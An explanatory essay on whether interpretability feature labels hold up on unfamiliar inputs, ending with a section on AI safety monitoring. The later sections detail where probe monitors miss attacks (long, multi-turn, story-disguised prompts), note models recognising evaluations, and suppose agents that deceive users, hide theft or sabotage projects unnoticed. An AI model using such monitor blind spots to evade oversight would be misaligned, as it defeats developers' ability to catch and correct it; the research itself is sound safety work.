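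The test used latents that fired on both the English original of a sentence and its Russian paraphrase. The two texts differ in script, language and wording, so a latent that fires on both probably responds to the meaning. Karne discarded latents whose Neuronpedia labels described spelling, formatting or a particular language. The table shows how often the remaining latents did not fire on other versions of the same sentences.

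| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents did not fire on 7.3% of the English paraphrases, 25.6% of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. One latent labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The latents still captured much of the meaning across languages, since they fired on only about 4% of unrelated Cyrillic sentences.

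The two Serbian columns contain the same sentences in different alphabets, so meaning can't explain the difference between them. The difference is negligible at layer 16, but at layer 53 the latents miss the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.23 to 1.48. Two smaller Gemma models showed the same pattern. In the smallest, the latents in the last layer tested missed 58.2% of the Cyrillic sentences.

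Karne suggests that latents work worst on the forms of a language that the model saw least in training. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of web pages in a large public crawl, compared with 6% to 7% for Russian and under 0.3% for Serbian. Serbian websites also seem to use Latin script more than Cyrillic. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it by varying the training data.

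Someone reading the labels would have had no warning of these misses. For 60 of them, Karne compared the label with the latent's strongest examples on Neuronpedia, and the label fitted them at least partly in 92% of cases. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in the sentence that the latent had missed in only 58% of cases.

In 42% of the sampled misses, the label did not fit the sentence, so the latent's error was firing on the English and Russian versions. For example, a latent labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on three versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. The miss rates therefore measure how inconsistently a latent responds to versions of one sentence, not how often its label wrongly predicts that it will fire. That second rate could be lower.

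The study has other limits:

- Karne chose latents that already fired on the English and Russian sentences, which favours those languages. The gap between them and Serbian is therefore an upper bound. The comparison between the two scripts is unaffected, because neither took part in the selection.
- A latent that fired in the middle of a sentence and not at its end counted as silent.
- A more general latent may have fired in place of the missing one, as in feature absorption.
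- All the labels came from one website and described one family of models, and Karne alone judged the 60 misses, knowing which script each one involved.

### A "living room" latent and a punctuation latent

A latent that is nearly perfect in English can also fail in another language. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built classifiers from the SAE latents of Gemma-2-9B for 113 tasks. One task was to recognise sentences that mention a living room. A single latent, labelled "mentions of living rooms", had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent fired most strongly on the English version and didn't fire on the French at all.

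Rewording the label to "the English phrase 'living room'" would fix the mismatch and help someone who wants to know what the latent does, but someone who needs to find living rooms in French text would have to look for another latent.

Reading a latent's label can also expose a fault in the data. One task was to tell text written by ChatGPT from text written by people, and a latent that fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82. The classifiers read the model's activations at the last token, and in this dataset the AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The latent's score relied on this shortcut in the data. So did an ordinary probe, which responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

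If researchers can recognise shortcuts from the labels, they might improve a classifier by removing the suspect latents. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on three tasks where classifiers did badly on altered test data. For each task, they took the eight latents that best separated the two groups and had one language model label them. Another model ranked the latents by relevance, with spurious-looking ones lower, and the researchers dropped latents from the bottom of the list.

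Keeping only the top latent raised the AUROC on altered data by 0.024 for living rooms and by 0.052 for judging whether a text answers a question. In the third task, classifying historical figures as politicians, the researchers concluded that the classifier needed all eight latents. The gains were small compared with the drop caused by the altered data, so most of that drop came from relevant latents that didn't work on the altered data, which pruning can't fix.

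### Latents that did carry over

Some SAE latents follow a concept through large changes in form. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for latents in Gemma 2 that track whether a question is answerable. They picked the latents using 2,000 questions about short passages, some of which the passage didn't answer. They then tested them on other kinds of question:

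- short questions of a similar style from another dataset
- yes-or-no questions about a passage
- equations, some of which contained a variable with no given value
- questions about the age of a person in an article, who was either a famous actor or someone with an invented name

The last set is close to a pure counterfactual test because only the name changes. A model can answer the question about Gerard Butler but not the one about Tania Scott, an invented person.

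The best latents were right about 80% of the time on questions like those used to choose them, compared with about 90% for an ordinary probe. Results on the new sets varied widely. Several latents did well on the equations. A few of the top latents matched the probe on the similar questions and did well on the names, where the probe did badly, but they did poorly on the yes-or-no questions. Rewording the instructions around the passages in five ways made little difference to the latents or the probe.

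The researchers also searched each dataset separately and found a latent with over 80% accuracy on every one. Suitable latents existed, but the standard method of choosing the best latents on one dataset often missed them. When the researchers chose latents on the yes-or-no questions instead, the results were considerably worse. The evidence comes from only one family of models, and a few good transfers among many candidates may be partly due to luck. Still, the results show that when a latent fails on new data, the search may have missed another latent in the same dictionary that fits the label better.

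### Searching for disagreements

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, combined both kinds of test. Earlier researchers had found "reasoning features" by looking for latents that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, but reasoning text is also full of words such as "wait", "but" and "let". Ma and colleagues called a latent a reasoning feature only if it fired much more on reasoning than on other text, did not fire on other text that merely contained phrases typical of reasoning, and kept firing when the reasoning was reworded.

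In 22 setups with different models, layers and datasets, researchers repeated the usual search for reasoning latents and kept the 100 best candidates from each. They then took a few of the words that most strongly activate each latent and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the setup. For each of the rest, a language model generated a hypothesis about what the latent was responding to, then tested it by writing texts without reasoning that activated the latent and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. No latent stayed inactive on both kinds of text without reasoning and active on the paraphrases.

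Part of this result may come from how the researchers measured the effect of the inserted words. They compared the rise in activation with how much the activation normally varies on such texts. A latent that is almost always inactive on these texts varies very little, so a faint response can count as a large effect. This problem doesn't affect the results for paraphrases that deactivated latents.

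Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might capture the word "wait" rather than reasoning itself. Suppose that each piece of reasoning adds a cue of strength 1 to the model's activations along one fixed direction. It also adds a component of about the same total size that varies from text to text and spreads over 100 other directions, with a typical strength of 0.1 in each. If the SAE's sparsity penalty subtracts 0.2 from every strength and sets anything below 0.2 to zero, the cue survives at 0.8. Only about 1% of the varied component's squared strength survives, so the SAE keeps almost nothing but the cue.

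Latents can be fragile even to very small changes in the input. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed a single token in each text, choosing the change to disturb the SAE as much as possible. Across their tests on several open models, this could switch more than 60% of the selected latents on or off, and the share was about 90% for switching latents off.

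The researchers then checked whether the model's own activations had changed as much. They trained probes for broad properties, such as whether a text has a positive tone, and compared the probes' miss rates before and after the changes. The rates rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, so the disturbance seems to be mostly in the SAE. But the search targeted the latents, so the result doesn't show that probes would still work under a search aimed at them. A latent's concept is also usually narrower than "positive tone", so a one-token change could remove the narrow concept and leave the broad one.

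Li and colleagues also had a language model replace one word in each text with a synonym, without trying to disrupt the latents. The set of most active latents changed by about 30%, but none of the selected latents switched on or off. Ordinary rewording thus disrupts those latents much less than a deliberate search for damaging edits does. A platform whose users have no reason to fool a detector could reasonably give more weight to the synonym result.

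### Changing the activation instead of the input

All these tests measure when a feature fires. To find out whether the model uses the feature, researchers change the activations directly and watch the output. In activation patching, they record some of the model's activations on text A and insert them while it processes text B. Huang and colleagues' experiment on "The year after 2000 is" was a test of this kind.

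Researchers who want to test a single direction $v$ of length 1 change only the strength along that direction:

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Even if the model then behaves as though the labelled property had changed, the direction may not represent that property. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed this.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$. It has three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the output always equals the third.

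Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the output for an input of 5, although the patch doesn't change the third unit, which normally carries the signal. Because the first unit differs between the two inputs, the patch also changes the second unit, which then affects the output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

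They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should answer "Mary", and earlier work had found that it does so partly by tracking which name came first. The researchers searched for directions that would flip this information when patched, looking in the residual stream and in one layer's neurons, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task.

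The table shows the average fall in the model's preference for the right name. A fall above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| Activations patched | Fall in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons in the layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
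| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, minus the part that can't affect later steps | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching all the neurons slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction within them weakened it by almost half. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't influence the output, which is the check they recommend. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect under this check, so they consider it genuine.

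In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how networks spread information over many units. They also argue the check would rule out good directions. In the small network, when they removed the part of the third unit's direction that can't affect the output, patching along the remainder gave 1.8 instead of 5, even though the third unit is the one that carries the signal.

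That calculation leaves the remainder at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the definition of a patch requires, gives the full 5. The illusory direction's remainder also gives 5 after rescaling, because both remainders point along $(0, 2, 1)$. The check gives the same result for both directions in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right that it isn't a reliable test in general. In GPT-2 it did separate the two directions clearly.

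Their objections to the GPT-2 evidence are stronger. The supposed illusion flipped only 4.2% of the answers, and they take this as a failure to find anything. They also note that the model's preference for the right name can halve without changing the answer, for example when that name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that three parts of a model that each shifted the preference by half would together change the answer.

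Makelov and colleagues also ran an experiment on factual knowledge, fitting each direction to one pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may have learned only to produce one particular answer. Interventions can therefore also suffer from the problem of a finite sample, and Wu and colleagues recommend fitting on many examples and testing on others.

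Both groups accept that a patch can work through units that don't normally carry the signal, but they disagree about what to call it. For someone checking a label, a successful patch therefore shows how a direction can affect the output, but not whether the model relies on that direction when nobody intervenes.

Patching an SAE latent adds another complication, because the SAE's reconstruction leaves out part of the original activation. If a researcher replaces the activation with an edited reconstruction, the missing part may cause the change in behaviour. According to the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, researchers can avoid this by adding only the change in the latent to the original activation:

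$$h' = h + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i$$

The survey also recommends comparing the result with the results of same-size edits in other directions, and using values that the latent takes on real text.

### A test plan for the "harm" feature

To test her label, the researcher with the "harm" pattern first fixes the threshold and writes down what counts as harm, for example "would help or encourage someone to hurt people". By that definition, a pesticide safety data sheet isn't harmful. She then collects 300 harmful texts without using the feature to choose them.

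From these texts, and from harmless documents that resemble them, she makes ten groups of 300.

| Change | Does the label apply? | Groups | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same request in new wording | Yes | 1 | Miss |
| Translation into three other languages, one of them in two scripts | Yes | 4 | Miss |
| Smallest edit that removes the harm | No | 1 | False alarm |
| Harmless look-alikes: data sheets, coroners' reports, crime news, first-aid guides | No | 4 | False alarm |

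People have to read all 3,000 texts and decide whether the label applies, without seeing the feature's activation. If a language model wrote the edits and 6% were wrong, as in *UNMASK*, each group would contain about 18 wrongly labelled texts. Native speakers have to check the translations. In Karne's study, they corrected 88 of the 300 Serbian paraphrases.

By the rule of three, a group with no mismatches has an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. But if the true error rate were 1% in all ten groups, at least one would show no mismatches about 40% of the time. Testing about 530 texts per group would reduce that chance to 5%.

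Judging by results for other features, she will probably find mismatches, in which case 300 texts are enough for a useful estimate of the error rate. If 15 of the 300 paraphrases fail, the error rate for paraphrases is probably between 3% and 8%. She can also use the pattern of errors to reword the label. If the feature fails only on translations, "harm, in English" may be accurate. If it fires on data sheets and coroners' reports but not on crime news, she should remove the lethal doses from the data sheets and see whether it stops firing.

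If her feature is an SAE latent, she should add a group of texts to test for absorption. To choose them, she can follow *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tests each latent on up to 50 texts where it fires, 50 random texts where it is silent, and 50 where it is silent but a latent with a similar direction fires. She is likely to find misses among the harmful texts in the last group. That group won't include every absorbed case, since the latent that took over the word "short" pointed in a rather different direction from the letter probe.

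Next, she gives the feature to a colleague who hasn't seen her list and allows him, say, 500 attempts to find texts where the feature doesn't match its label. Each mismatch shows that her list was incomplete, but not how much the mismatch matters. To estimate that, she can collect 300 more texts of the same kind and measure the error rate on them.

She needs an intervention only if she wants to claim that the model uses the feature. The texts with the smallest edits work well for this, because each harmful text has a nearly identical harmless partner. She should choose the direction using some pairs, patch along it on others, and compare the effect with that of patches of the same size along other directions.

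Even a feature that passes every test has been tested with only one change at a time. The ten groups allow 45 pairs of changes, and testing each pair with 300 texts would take 13,500 more texts, although some pairs make no sense. The plan also leaves out harmful texts that her readers would not recognise as harmful, kinds of text that neither she nor her colleague thought of, and searches by people with more time than her colleague had. She has to run the tests again if the developer trains the model further.

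## Why the rare inputs matter most for AI safety

A moderator who uses a "harm" feature to find texts worth reading loses little if it misjudges an odd leaflet. AI safety researchers have more to lose, because they want labelled features to reveal a dangerous act or a hidden goal before an AI system does any damage. Their worry about untested inputs goes like this:

1. Developers use labelled features and probes to monitor AI systems and to judge what goals those systems have.
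2. The situations in which a wrong goal would do great damage are rare or have never happened, so the test data contain few of them or none.
3. Optimisation pushes towards extreme cases, where a feature and its label are more likely to differ.
4. So a label's average accuracy on test data is weak evidence about safety.

### The arithmetic of rare cases

If one input in 10 million is dangerous, a detector that misses every dangerous input and gets everything else right is 99.99999% accurate. By the rule of three, a random sample would need about 30 million inputs to have a 95% chance of containing a dangerous one.

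Whether rare misses cause most of a detector's harm depends on how bad each miss is. Suppose a detector misses a dangerous input about once in every 10 million inputs. It is also wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs, and each of those errors does one unit of damage. The misses then do more expected damage than the ordinary errors if each miss does more than 100,000 units. A spam filter will probably never meet that condition, but a detector that guards against sabotage of a power grid easily could.

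The rare inputs on which a feature differs from a concept are often high-stakes ones. Suppose a researcher labels a feature "trying to help the user", but it really tracks "trying to get the user's approval". The two go together wherever users can check the system's work. They differ where users can't check it, perhaps because the system knows far more than they do. A wrong goal could do the most damage in those situations, and nobody can supply reliable labels for them, as with the two reporters in the vault.

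Developers can add dangerous situations to test data by staging them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists simulated attacks and recorded incidents among the tests of the company's monitoring. But a model may be able to tell a staged situation from a real one. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method of translating activations into text and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. A feature that behaves well in a staged test may respond differently when the model believes the situation is real.

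### How much developers rely on labels

OpenAI's internal monitoring starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally human review. Google has also deployed probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

Monitors that read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch less as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from seeking a complete account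 of how models work to safety research that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already uses monitors in production that build on tools for translating activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

In these examples, developers rely on labelled activations as one defence among several. That makes a wrong label less dangerous if the other defences work on the inputs where the label fails, but how often they do is uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

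### What optimisation does to a good measure

Under Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting cases with high scores also selects for noise that happens to raise the score. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, someone's intervention breaks the relationship, as when a teacher raises a test score by changing the mark. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the measure.

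Extremal Goodhart can arise because people fitted a simple rule to a narrow range of cases, or because the relationship changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds what it was built to withstand. Its readings might predict damage well in ordinary weather but poorly in the worst storms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that extremal Goodhart often arrives with little or no warning, because it involves a sharp change in behaviour.

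Suppose an AI system chooses among plans by their score on a feature labelled "good for the user". The plans' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score equals the true value, except that one plan in 100,000, chosen at random, scores 10 points too high. Across all plans, the correlation between score and true value is 0.9995. The table shows what happens as the system becomes more selective.

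| Plans selected by score | Share with a wrong score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.01% | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 0.1% | 2.66 |
| Top 0.1% | 1% | 3.34 |
| Top 0.01% | 10% | 3.59 |
| Top 0.001% | Almost 100% | About 0 |

When a system selects plans by their score, choosing from a smaller top-scoring fraction improves the plans until the system reaches the top 0.01%. At the top 0.001%, the selected plans are on average no better than plans picked at random. Someone who tested the score on 10,000 random plans would have about a 90% chance of finding no wrong scores.

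The collapse depends on the errors being large. If the wrong scores were only half a point too high, the system could keep selecting harder and still get better plans. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove more generally that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between measure and goal, meaning how common very large discrepancies are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the outcome benign when the goal has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail becomes heavier, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

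To judge whether optimising against a feature is safe, a developer needs to know how large its worst errors are, which average accuracy hardly reflects. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a formal model, that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe by maximising a proxy reward unless an astronomical amount of information went into specifying the proxy. The paper also gives a reason for moderation, since a proxy can improve on present performance, however little information it contains, if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

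Kramár and colleagues saw two of these effects on a small scale when they used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions with the best scores. In one task, it searched for prompts that would get harmful requests past the safeguards. The scoring counted a missing response as a success, and some early runs produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers. The researchers fixed this by counting a missing response as a failure. In another task, AlphaEvolve searched for better probes. Part of the early improvement in their scores seems to have been luck, because the probes improved less on the test data.

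The argument from optimisation applies when developers train a model to lower its "deception" reading or keep whichever version of a model scores best, and when an attacker tries many prompts. It is weaker when a monitor reads the activations of a system that isn't trying to avoid it, because there is no search for cases where the feature and the concept differ.

### Natural abstractions

The argument depends on features that fit their labels on familiar inputs but not on strange ones. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect this less often. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth claims that for most systems, the information relevant to things far away is much smaller than a full description of the system. For example, you can predict a sled's speed without knowing the position of every molecule in it. He also claims that many kinds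 of mind will learn roughly the same summaries, which are the high-level concepts people use. If so, an AI system would probably have a concept of a tree that matches ours, even for trees unlike any in the test data.

In the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth adds that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, meaning none is arbitrarily close to another, so a few examples that point near one are enough to identify it. He argues that people could not otherwise learn a word's meaning from as few examples as they do. If he is right, this is another reason to dismiss the arbitrary extensions that fit the researcher's 400 texts.

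One commenter finds this more plausible for "tree" than for "justice", since human ideas of justice depend on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. "Harm" is probably in between. Another commenter separates the claim that useful abstractions exist from the stronger claim that only one natural set of them exists, and thinks that competing scientific schools are evidence against the stronger claim.

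A third commenter gives an example from American law, which traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land "to an indefinite extent". The invention of the aeroplane raised the question of whether landowners could forbid flights overhead, and the law changed so that they couldn't. The old concept of ownership had worked well before this case arose. Studying the concept more closely could not have shown whether it covered flights, because people had to decide that.

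Discreteness also doesn't rule out the rival concepts that have caused trouble in practice. Probes have confused "harmful" with "phrased like a dangerous request", and "lying" with "breaking the prompt's instructions", and all four could be natural abstractions. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a detailed review of Wentworth's work, also criticises that work's progress so far and its relevance to alignment.

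### Whether networks converge

If many networks learn the same concepts, their activations should be alike in some way. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. As evidence for this, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that vision models that generalise well resemble one another more and align more strongly with responses in the human brain.

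Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making a network larger can by itself raise the usual similarity scores. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores the same networks get when the pairing between their inputs is shuffled, and most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The models' representations still matched on which inputs are close neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

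You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, asked whether the agreement was really limited to neighbours. They used two comparisons:

- **Neighbours.** For each input, they listed the nearest others in each model and measured how much the lists overlapped.
- **Overall structure.** They joined all the inputs into one network with the shortest possible total length, and counted the links that both models' networks shared.

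After correction, agreement remained robust on both comparisons and generally rose with the models' capacity. It weakened when You and colleagues also required the lengths of the shared links to match. They weighted each shared link by

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\ln d_X - \ln d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the link's lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller $\tau$ is stricter. A link that is 10% longer in one model has a weight of 0.91 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.00007 at $\tau = 0.01$. The stricter settings demand almost identical lengths, so failing them isn't very damaging to the hypothesis.

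Small differences in where networks place a concept matter when a feature has a threshold. Two networks can agree that pesticide data sheets belong next to first-aid guides and poison warnings, and still disagree about whether the data sheets count as "harm". Agreement about neighbours makes it likely that a network has a concept in roughly the right place, but it doesn't show how the network will classify a borderline text.

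Much of the similarity between language models may also come from their architecture rather than what they learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 models on 800 reasoning problems using CKA, a similarity score from 0 to 1. The score was 0.875 for activations before the models' decisions and 0.274 for activations after them. Networks with random weights scored higher than trained ones.

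These averages may not hold for unusual inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that what models are trained to do strongly affects how well a similarity measured on one dataset carries over to others. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) notes that earlier work established convergence over groups of inputs. Its method can identify single images that raise or lower the agreement between vision and language models.

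*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested image classifiers on pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, and on microscope images, neither of which is a category in ImageNet. People can easily recognise each as a kind, but the classifiers' activations varied much more within each kind than within familiar categories, and they gave the images many unrelated labels.

The other experiment used metamers, artificial inputs that an algorithm adjusts until they produce the same activations in a network as a real input. As *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) recounts, Jenelle Feather and colleagues made metamers for more than a dozen image classifiers in 2023. Metamers for late layers looked like noise to people, who did little better than guessing when classifying them. According to *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble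 Metamers* (2025), other networks couldn't recognise them either, so the strange inputs that match a real one in late layers differ from network to network. Training the networks to resist adversarial attacks narrowed the gap between networks and people but didn't close it.

Metamers are extreme inputs found by an algorithm that searched for them, so they don't show how often ordinary new situations cause trouble. But they are evidence against expecting networks and people to agree on every input, since these networks recognised ordinary photographs well and still had little in common with people, or with one another, on inputs very unlike those photographs.

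### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar place

A dangerous situation may be new even if its parts are familiar. An AI agent that hides its theft of its developer's funds would be doing something unprecedented, but "hide", "theft" and "funds" are all common in its training data. A detector that works on each part might therefore work on the combination, although interference between features can make it unreliable on new combinations.

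Kramár and colleagues came close to testing this idea directly. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts included such requests and code, but they were all short. Some test prompts, up to about a million tokens long, hid such a request in code from public repositories.

The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed. The final column is a weighted average over all tests, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

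| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| New probe that Kramár and colleagues selected | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
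| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed nearly 90% of the long attacks, while the new probe missed 3%. The attention probe's weighted error was only 0.89 percentage points higher, so someone who compared the two by weighted error alone might have thought the difference minor.

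The simplest probe averages its scores over all tokens, so it can miss a harmful request in a long input. Suppose each token of the request scores 5 and each ordinary token scores −1. A 100-token request averages 5 on its own, but when it is inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is −0.999 and the probe does not flag it.

The new probe averages over sliding windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so the surrounding code can't dilute the request. But a longer prompt then has more chances to cause a false alarm. If one ordinary window in a million scored too high, and windows were independent, a prompt with 900,000 windows would cause a false alarm about 59% of the time. Another design that takes the highest score caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe.

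These results support the idea of familiar parts fairly well. The new probe was trained only on short prompts and still caught 97% of the long attacks, so the information was in the activations and carried over. But the attention probe failed with the same training examples, so a given detector may not recognise a situation even when it consists of familiar parts.

However, the selected probe missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts harmlessly and becomes malicious over several messages, although its training data included such conversations. It also missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. No method was best on every kind of input, and Kramár and colleagues say that their method doesn't much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

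These repairs show that developers can fix a failure on unfamiliar inputs once they know what kind of input causes it. Kramár and colleagues built a test for long prompts because they expected users to send them. But nobody builds a test for a kind of input they don't expect, so the table has no results for it.

### Several imperfect detectors

Developers can also combine detectors that fail on different inputs. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is $r$. The share that both miss is

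$$m^2 + r\,m(1-m), \qquad m = 0.1$$

If two detectors each miss 10% of cases, both miss the same case 1% of the time when their misses are independent and 5.5% of the time when the misses have a correlation of 0.5. With a correlation of 1, they miss exactly the same cases, so the second detector adds nothing.

The detectors in the Gemini results had different weaknesses. The attention probe missed 87.9% of the long attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same prompts as text, missed 6.1%. Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, in which a probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. The cascade passed about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although these estimates are very uncertain.

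In a cascade, the language model reads only the inputs about which the probe is unsure, so it can't catch an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless. A probe that averages over tokens could have made this error on the attacks buried in long code, because the ordinary code pulls the score far towards "harmless". Sending a small random share of confident cases to the language model as well would reveal such errors if they were common, but would rarely catch one that occurs once in ten million inputs.

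Detectors are also more likely to fail together on strange inputs than on ordinary ones. Two probes on the same layer read the same activations, so both fail if the model hasn't represented the danger there. A probe and a language model trained on the same examples can miss the same kinds of input. An attacker who can test prompts against the whole system will look for one that gets past every detector. Adding detectors is still worthwhile, but multiplying their average miss rates overstates how well they protect against the inputs that matter most.

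### Monitoring a system and reading its goal

A monitor that misses many dangerous acts can still be useful, especially if a system has to act many times to do damage. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to sabotage a project and a monitor has a 30% chance of catching each one. If the chances are independent, the agent completes all 20 steps unnoticed about 0.08% of the time. One catch may be enough for the developer to stop the agent and study what it did. The monitor is much less useful if the damage takes a single step, because it then misses 70% of cases, or if whatever makes it miss one step makes it miss the others too.

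Developers can judge a monitor partly by its average performance on each kind of dangerous input they can test, and by comparing it with alternatives at the same cost. They can improve it as they find new kinds. By this standard, the selected Gemini probe is a reasonable first filter. It misses 42% of disguised attacks, but it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model and passes doubtful cases on.

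If we take a feature to show that a system is trying to help its users, we are predicting what the system would do in situations that haven't arisen, including those where it could gain by deceiving them. The claim can be false if the system would choose its own advantage in just one situation, no matter how well the feature fits the label elsewhere.

Evidence that a system has a bad goal is easier to get than evidence that it doesn't. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that it aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". For example, if a model inserts a security flaw into monitoring code, researchers can collect evidence about whether it was scheming or confused in that one case, without needing assurance about every other input. The team also thinks interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights, including unexpected ones, but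 weak at being complete or precise.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit results fit this division. In a benchmark where AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to translated activations did better than those without, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. If a translation suggests a hidden goal, the auditor can check for it by other means, as the researchers did with their findings about Claude Opus 4.6. The auditor learns much less if no translation mentions a hidden goal, because the method may have missed it or the inputs may not have brought it out.

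A developer can make a narrower claim that the evidence does support, such as "the deception feature didn't fire on the kinds of task we tested, and it fired on most of the deceptive examples we built". That may justify letting a system do those tasks under supervision. It doesn't justify giving the system new powers that would put it in situations the tests didn't cover. The developer would have to run new tests first, and would still need safeguards that don't depend on the label being right.
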